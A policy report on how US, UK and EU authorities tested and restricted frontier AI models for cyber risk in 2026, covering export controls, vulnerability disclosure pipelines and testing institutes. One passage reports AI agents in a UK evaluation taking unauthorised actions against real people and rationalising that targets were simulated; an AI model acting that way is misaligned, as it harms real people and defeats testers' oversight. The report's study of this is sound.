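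The disagreement is therefore mostly about evidence, limits and who checks the decision. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials have only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and private pressure. In June, a milder order might have required Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report within a few days, or to send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model in the meantime. People using Fable for other work could have kept using it.

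Officials would also need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could learn the technique. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's method would score low on added ability. The scale could give officials a clearer basis for acting, but they should not adopt it as is, because the companies whose models they would be restricting are helping to write it.

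### What a president can do without Congress

A president can ask companies to cooperate and tell agencies what to buy, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to give private companies orders. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Trump cited no statute for testing in the June order, so the government can only compel testing under laws Congress passed for other purposes. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test, and perhaps license, advanced models.

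Export controls can stop a company from sending a model's parameters abroad, and perhaps from selling dangerous answers to foreigners. They do not directly compel anyone to take a test, though officials can make a good result a condition of a licence. They are a weak basis for keeping a model from American customers. In June they did so only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and a company that checked its customers' nationality in advance might have kept its American service running.

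The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rules, comes closer to making testing compulsory. It lets a president demand information from companies and require them to fill defence orders before other work. Officials could probably use it to obtain test results, and might try to make a developer accept a contract for government testing. Stopping a public release would be much further from the act's purpose, which is to secure supplies for national defence. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

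Sanctions law looks even less promising. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in a national emergency, and the Treasury has used it to cut Russia off from some cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

Open-weight models raise a further constitutional question, because publishing their parameters may count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing system for parameters include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

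Courts could review some of these actions more easily than others. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI would have had a harder time because it had agreed to a request. To win, it would probably have had to show that the request was really a threat.

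### Favouritism and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months when Lutnick's letter arrived. The company had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

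Judges disagreed about how far to defer to the military. In April an appeals court refused to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, weighing financial harm to one company against interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On August 27, in a separate court, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling.

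This history made it hard to trust the June controls, whatever the officials' motives were. Hegseth celebrated them, saying that each day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The administration also reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking skills. But the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to hurt it. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks and asked OpenAI for a delay too. Lutnick could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing the evidence and explaining why it applied to Fable and not to its competitors.

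Secret approval invites suspicion even when officials act honestly, since organisations cannot find out why they were refused early access. Conner warns that officials could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened.

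Large developers may not mind such a system. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that companies with good access to the White House can gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from clear rules that also help smaller competitors. OpenAI's complaint in June is some evidence against this, but the company asked for a repeatable process and did not object to government involvement in general. The James Madison Institute fears that the government could demand more in return for approval over time. An administration that first asks only to test a model's hacking ability could later demand changes to its political answers, and a company with billions of dollars depending on a release might agree.

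### The September accord

Trump called the self-policing accord that AI chief executives signed in September "morally binding", but that does not make it a law or a contract. A company that breaks a moral promise may lose the trust of customers, officials and its own staff, but a court will not normally make it keep the promise or pay damages.

Such promises can gain legal force in other ways. If a company repeats one to its customers and then breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to charge the company with deception. The commission's chairman also helps lead the task force that follows up on the accord. Agencies could also write the promises into their contracts for AI services and cancel the contracts of companies that break them.

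Even without those steps, the signatories had seen the government withdraw one company's models over a weakness that the company considered minor. They might reasonably expect trouble if they ignored the accord, though nobody outside the administration could say how much. This uncertainty may make companies more careful, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they keep their promises willingly or out of fear.

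### Bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. The bills under discussion would fill different gaps.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of export-controlled technology. The House passed it in January, and it was still pending at the end of June. It would fix the weakest part of the legal case for Lutnick's letter, because the department would no longer have to argue that using a model is the same as receiving a copy. The bill would strengthen the power the government used in June, but it would not by itself require testing or define what counts as a safe model.

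Representative Jay Obernolte's planned Great American AI Act would make CAISI permanent, but the agency would still need developers' consent to test their models unless Congress also gave it the power to demand access.

The Center for American Progress describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems the June cases exposed. Conner wants any law on the subject to force the government to disclose restrictions, let companies challenge them in court and perhaps allow Congress to overturn them. He would apply these protections whichever legal authority the president used. Without that condition, an administration could avoid the new safeguards by sending another export control letter.

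## What happens to the vulnerabilities that models find?

When a model finds a flaw in someone else's software, users are no safer until they install a patch. First, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, check that nobody has already reported it, and notify the maintainer, the person or company that looks after the code. The maintainer then writes a patch, suppliers pass it on, and each user installs it. In May 2026, six weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the delays now came from verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

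### From candidate to report

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The totals exclude flaws that Glasswing members find in their own products, which are probably the larger share. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project.

| Stage | Total on November 2, 2026 | Who does the work |
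|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Anthropic's models |
| Checked by outside experts | 6,376 | Six security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms and Anthropic |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 | Maintainers of 680 projects |
| Patched | 629 | The same maintainers |

To check a flaw, a firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. This takes skilled people, and by November the firms had checked only one candidate flaw in six. Anthropic says that it and the firms also know of many confirmed flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 flaws without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request.

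The firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real. But these include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as a bug in code that users can't normally reach.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than the model does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look severe. Flaws the model has overrated are therefore more likely to reach maintainers, some of them volunteers, who may then rush to review reports that could have waited.

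Duplicate reports waste time. Analysts working with CISA compare each new report with published flaws and old cases before they put the finder in touch with the software's maker, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). Anthropic also has to filter out duplicates among its own findings. Its public ledger, which has one entry per flaw, listed two entries as duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November.

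VulnCheck seems to have misread this jump as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and flaws that were already known are listed as "withdrawn". Outsiders do sometimes find a flaw first, since Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But most of the duplicates came from Anthropic's models finding the same bug more than once, and Anthropic had already reported many of them to maintainers before it noticed the repetition.

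### Deadlines for maintainers

Anthropic has so far given maintainers 90 days before it makes a flaw public. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

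When a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. CISA is one such coordinator in the United States. It sponsors VINCE, a secure platform hosted by Carnegie Mellon University where finders and software makers can discuss a flaw in private. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows people to report flaws anonymously.

A shorter deadline makes sense if another model could find the same flaw next week. But it will be hard on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly. The new policy also includes a commitment to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Even so, a project with two volunteers and 40 serious flaws may not be able to meet a 30-day deadline at a sustainable pace.

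Some maintainers have set their own limits on vulnerability reports. According to KIberblick, curl's developers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since October 26, because of an "avalanche" of such reports. This saves the developers work, but attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the developers do.

### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

The most quoted figure for Glasswing's results comes from the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws were marked fixed.

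Other ways of counting give very different results. VulnCheck divided the 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%, and called it a "staggering failure". But maintainers have never seen most of those candidates, so the figure measures the whole process, including Anthropic's own backlog. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. It counts a flaw as patched if the maintainer released a fix after the report, even if they never answered it. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", so it is unclear why the ledger marks only 217 flaws that way.

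Garrity's conclusion in November that fixing had stalled also depends on which count is used. Between his September and November reviews, the ledger's total rose only from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. Maintainers were apparently releasing about a hundred fixes a month that the ledger did not record as fixes.

The usual explanation for the low figures is that fixes take time, and it has some merit. More than half of the reported flaws appeared in the ledger after September, so the 90 days had probably not run out for many of them. In May, Anthropic added that it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it.

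Time only partly explains the low number of patches. Anthropic also called the low number a real problem and said it was adding work to an overloaded system. By November, maintainers had left more than 1,400 of its reports unanswered. Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this estimate leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws that already have a patch.

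Companies that repair their own code seem to be much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used an older model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to convince an outside maintainer that a flaw was real or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it.

### Getting the patch installed

A maintainer's patch is often only the first of several steps needed to protect users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it. But a company that builds wolfSSL into its routers has to add the new version to its own software, test it and send out an update. The router's owner then has to install that update, if the manufacturer still issues updates for that model. Anthropic warns that its count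 of patched flaws does not show how many users have installed the patches.

The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. The government can require faster patching on its own computers. By Tuesday, October 27, CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP that could let hackers take over web servers without a password (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). CISA can't set such a deadline for a private hospital, which may have to keep a scanner running while it waits for the manufacturer to approve the update.

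### The clearinghouse and GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until July 2, 2026, to form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to keep groups from scanning the same software, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

The White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, which launched on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Its government members are the White House, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department. The announcement also mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies but does not name any, so a maintainer can't tell from it whether anyone represents projects like theirs.

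CISA has done most of the visible work. In August it launched software that takes in vulnerability reports, helps to confirm them and removes duplicates, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that pass these checks become cases in VINCE, which remains CISA's main tool for coordinating disclosure. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* described the system as "CISA with some extra bits". CISA said the new software would add to private work on vulnerabilities, not replace it.

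The Treasury's role is less clear, although it developed the August software with CISA. In the launch announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked mainly about protecting banks and the financial system. The Treasury knows that industry well, but it has no obvious advantage in judging a flaw in a water pump's controller.

The clearinghouse could still be useful, because a shared list could spare maintainers some duplicates. One company's models alone produced more than 1,650, and several companies searching the same popular libraries would produce many more. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

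The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse can do little about the shortage of people who write patches. The White House said it would use existing powers and resources, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget. CISA is also losing experience. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

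A central list of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. In November, a cyber incident hit systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The Treasury is also responsible for the clearinghouse, though nothing links the incident to it.

In July the White House said that GOLD EAGLE had begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. It gave no numbers, and no public count of vulnerabilities received, confirmed or patched seems to have appeared since. Anthropic's ledger has faults, but it is public, so outsiders can dispute it.

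### When an agency would rather keep the flaw

The NSA's two jobs, defending American networks and breaking into foreign ones, conflict when it learns of a flaw in software that runs on both. In the best-known case, the NSA had reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before it lost control of the tool it used to do so. It warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attackers used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

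The US government weighs such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit for review any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A board drawn from intelligence, defence and civilian departments, including Commerce and the Treasury, then considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could provide. The board can decide that the government should tell the software's maker about the flaw, or that it should keep the flaw secret, in which case the board reconsiders the decision each year. The NSA provides the board's secretariat.

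The charter applies when the government learns of a new flaw, so it should cover flaws that a company's model finds during government testing. Suppose that NSA testers try Tamarack's unreleased model on a popular office router during the 30-day access period, and the model finds a new flaw in it. The testers would have to submit the flaw for review, even though the model belongs to Tamarack. If Tamarack's own staff found the flaw and told only the router's manufacturer, the government would have nothing to review.

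Confidentiality agreements could keep some vulnerabilities from being disclosed. The charter allows exceptions where an agreement with an outside partner restricts what the government may disclose. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure terms to protect developers' secrets but does not mention the equities process. If officials wrote those terms too broadly, a flaw in the router could stay secret under an agreement meant to protect Tamarack's model. Outsiders cannot check how broad the terms are because the framework is unpublished.

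The clearinghouse raises a similar question, because the order gives the NSA a consulting role there too. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said at the launch that the aim was "to relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". But the announcement did not rule out an agency using a reported flaw before a patch was ready. Companies take part voluntarily, and some might stop sending reports if they suspected an agency was doing this.

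The number of flaws is another difficulty. In its first public report on the process, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept. Officials can discuss a few dozen flaws a year one at a time, but they would need a default rule to handle thousands.

AI also weakens the case for secrecy. A flaw is valuable to the NSA only until someone else finds it, and if one model finds it in a government test, competing models will soon be able to find it too. A yearly review is therefore too slow. The agency might reply that a flaw that lasts two months is still worth having if it gives access to the right network. This may be true in rare cases, which a review board should decide.

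Some older reform proposals would apply here. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cyber officials, recommended moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and barring agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements with people who supply them with flaws. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill that Congress did not pass, would have put the process into law and made Homeland Security its chair.

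Neither proposal was designed for AI testing. To cover it, the framework could require testers to report any new flaw in real software to its maintainer within a few days, unless the board voted to keep the flaw secret. Disclosure would then be the default, and the NSA would have to argue for exceptions.

### Who gets early access?

The order's stated aims for choosing trusted partners are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, and many organisations would fit them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may be at a disadvantage when officials select partners. If so, early access would partly reward cooperation with the government, but it should depend on how many people a partner's software protects.

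Volunteer maintainers were largely left out at first, but since October 8 they have been able to ask Anthropic to scan their projects. They have to sort the results themselves, which is the part they have least time for. Anthropic has also put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), the grants will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits pay only for the use of a model, however, and a person still has to review every patch Anthropic's scanning tool suggests.

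AI companies can share the results of a scan more easily than access to the model. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot give the model other instructions. Someone who stole a customer's password could learn about flaws in that customer's code, but could not use the model to attack anyone else. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026).

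A small water utility writes little or no software, so a model that finds flaws in source code would be of limited use to it. It would benefit more from a short list of the updates that matter for its equipment and a technician to install them. The security tools that CISA is supposed to help it get would help little without staff to run them.

Foreign governments use much of the same software but depend on American companies for access to the models. In May, Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to bring more partners into Glasswing. The order gives allies no role in choosing trusted partners and does not specify whether they can be partners themselves. Cooperation on disclosure is further along. On July 15, CISA and the NSA issued joint guidance with British, Dutch and Japanese cyber bodies, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity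 Clearinghouse* (2026). European governments also have a source of information that doesn't depend on the US government. Since September 11, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, but these reports come too late to replace early access to a model.

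## How do other governments test models for cyber risk?

America's allies use much of the same software as the United States, but American companies own the leading models. An allied government can usually test one before release only if the developer agrees and the US government does not object. Britain has gained access through persuasion and now has more public testing experience than any other ally. The European Union can demand access by law, but it has been able to enforce that law only since August 2026.

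### How UK AISI gets access

Developers give UK AISI their models voluntarily, and ministers have been cautious about saying which ones. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July he told Parliament the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, a list that does not include xAI or Meta.

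The AI Security Institute can get much more access to models than an ordinary customer. The institute says that when it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with CAISI, the companies supplied non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked. The companies then fixed the weaknesses the testers found. Developers therefore get free testing from skilled attackers, which probably helps explain why they keep volunteering.

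The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's.

### Links with the intelligence agencies

UK AISI is a civilian body with close ties to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI's interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. National security leaders also sit on the institute's advisory board.

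The institute's main partner in cyber defence is the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. With the Zero Energy range, for example, the institute measured the danger and the centre told organisations how to respond. This arrangement is similar to the civilian hub that Biden's officials planned, but the British hub has adequate funding.

The two bodies also have a joint research programme with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on protecting models from theft (UK government, *Secure AI infrastructure*). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, believes this protection is urgently needed. He told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

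GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA, because it too breaks into foreign networks. Having a civilian institute as the developers' main contact reduces this conflict but does not remove it. The UK government has not said publicly how much GCHQ learns from the institute's tests, or whether GCHQ runs its own classified tests.

### What the institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued to publish results for named American models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in December, while CAISI's reports since June have been about Chinese models. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results to show general trends and does not rank individual models or developers.

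It has also published a good deal about its own mistakes. After agents in its July evaluation took unauthorised actions against real people, it released an incident report and later a research paper. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the evaluation in a simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

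The researchers recommend that testers treat an attack like this as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model's reasoning suggests it believed nobody was real. This advice is useful to anyone who runs a cyber range, including the NSA. If the incident had happened in a classified test, other testers might never have heard about it.

### What happens after a worrying result

The institute reports its findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release. Suppose UK AISI found in the first week of January that Tamarack's model could take over a hospital network unaided. It could tell Tamarack and alert ministers, and the National Cyber Security Centre could help hospitals prepare. But the institute could not stop Tamarack from releasing the model on January 11. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that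 relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

Narayan has not ruled out a law. eWeek points out that the law would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The choice matters because a model that can only answer questions cannot break into anything by itself, but the agents in July could act on real systems.

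The government's next step was more modest. According to Butcher, Narayan was due in October to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. These rules apply to companies that run critical infrastructure, so the changes would help officials learn about attacks but would not give UK AISI any power over developers.

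### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act puts the first duty to test on the developer. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts "cyber offense" among the systemic risks, along with chemical and biological incidents and loss of control.

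Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market, which refers to the developer's own evaluation, not a government test.

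A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show they are complying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but the law still applies to it.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

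The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office, which normally starts by requesting documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these requests the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge whether developers are complying without knowing how they trained their models and what the models can do.

The office can then evaluate the model itself in two situations. One is when the documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied. The other is when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text, sets out the steps:

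1. The AI Office consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission sends a request that gives the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine for refusing.
3. The developer provides access through its online interface or by other technical means, which can include source code.
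4. The office tests the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

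In the Tamarack example, the Commission would therefore have much more power than UK AISI, but might use that power too late. Tamarack would not need the Commission's approval to release its model, and each step of an evaluation takes time. Unless the office had started well before January, Europeans would probably be using the model before the testers had finished.

The office also has few people for this work. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Associated Press reported that the office was adding another 38, but Soares notes that those posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as one place to start.

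Fining an American developer would also have political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission may hesitate to penalise OpenAI or Anthropic, especially if it wants their help with cyber defence.

### ENISA and the national cyber agencies

Under Article 92, the AI Office decides whether to evaluate a model, though the Commission could ask outside specialists for help. The article does not mention ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, or national agencies such as Germany's BSI. ENISA has tested frontier models anyway, after negotiating with their developers.

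Those negotiations were slow. In the spring, Anthropic declined to meet ENISA and members of the European Parliament to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic had since offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing.

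Less than two weeks later, the US export controls shut down Mythos 5 for everyone. ENISA was testing the model by September 10, three months after its release. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency could use it only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had already given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

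The AI Office's new powers may have encouraged Anthropic, but they do not explain its original offer, which came two months before they took effect. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier crediting "constructive engagement" with the company. It is also unclear how much the powers would help with a model like Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market. A company that gave a model only to American partners could argue that the Act did not apply.

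The Commission wants to rely less on such negotiations. Its July action plan calls for a European centre to open in 2027 and evaluate models, including their cyber abilities. ENISA is helping to write guidance on how European organisations can get access to advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure test platform, due by the end of 2026, where hospitals, banks and energy companies can learn to use AI safely for cyber defence. The platform could give ENISA useful experience, but it is not part of the AI Act's enforcement.

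### Sharing methods, results and models

Testing methods are the easiest thing for governments to share, because they don't need a developer's permission to do so. In 2024 Britain helped launch an international network of AI institutes whose founding members included Canada, Japan and Singapore. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's science and technology department says UK AISI uses it to share good practice (DSIT, 2026). Membership does not give a country early access to anyone's models.

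On May 25, 2026, the British and Australian AI institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. They will also track how frontier models could help with cyberattacks and defence, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). The agreement could help Australia build its own testing programme, but it is not evidence that Australia's cyber agency already tests models. In July, American agencies and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies jointly issued guidance on disclosing software vulnerabilities. This is not evidence of testing either, because an agency can write such guidance without running a frontier model.

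Britain and the United States have shared much more, including early access to models and joint tests. Their most visible joint result, the July assessment of Kimi K3, covered a Chinese model that was already public. Sharing an unreleased American model is more sensitive, as the British learned in September.

### When Washington held models back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so the lack of testing could have been specific to Anthropic.

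On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's ONCD had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". This policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had finished testing that model first.

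The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. If a model can find flaws in Pentagon software, officials have a reason to patch them before anyone else uses the model. But this argument is weak for a model already on sale. After September 22, a hostile government could use the public versions, while British testers still lacked the special access they needed to measure the models' full abilities.

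Butcher writes that the White House's intervention also led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The official's remark about a standing policy fits this account, but the request Politico described was about models released three weeks later.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. Britain had lost some of its early access for about six weeks, and nothing made public since would prevent the White House from repeating the request. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had argued in September that any British AI strategy that depends on UK AISI for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

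That may be too pessimistic, since the Americans also benefit when UK AISI finds weaknesses in their products. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. The June export controls did not block British access for long either. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations after the controls ended, but UK AISI was testing it by July 25.

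The table compares the British and European arrangements with the American one as of December 2026.

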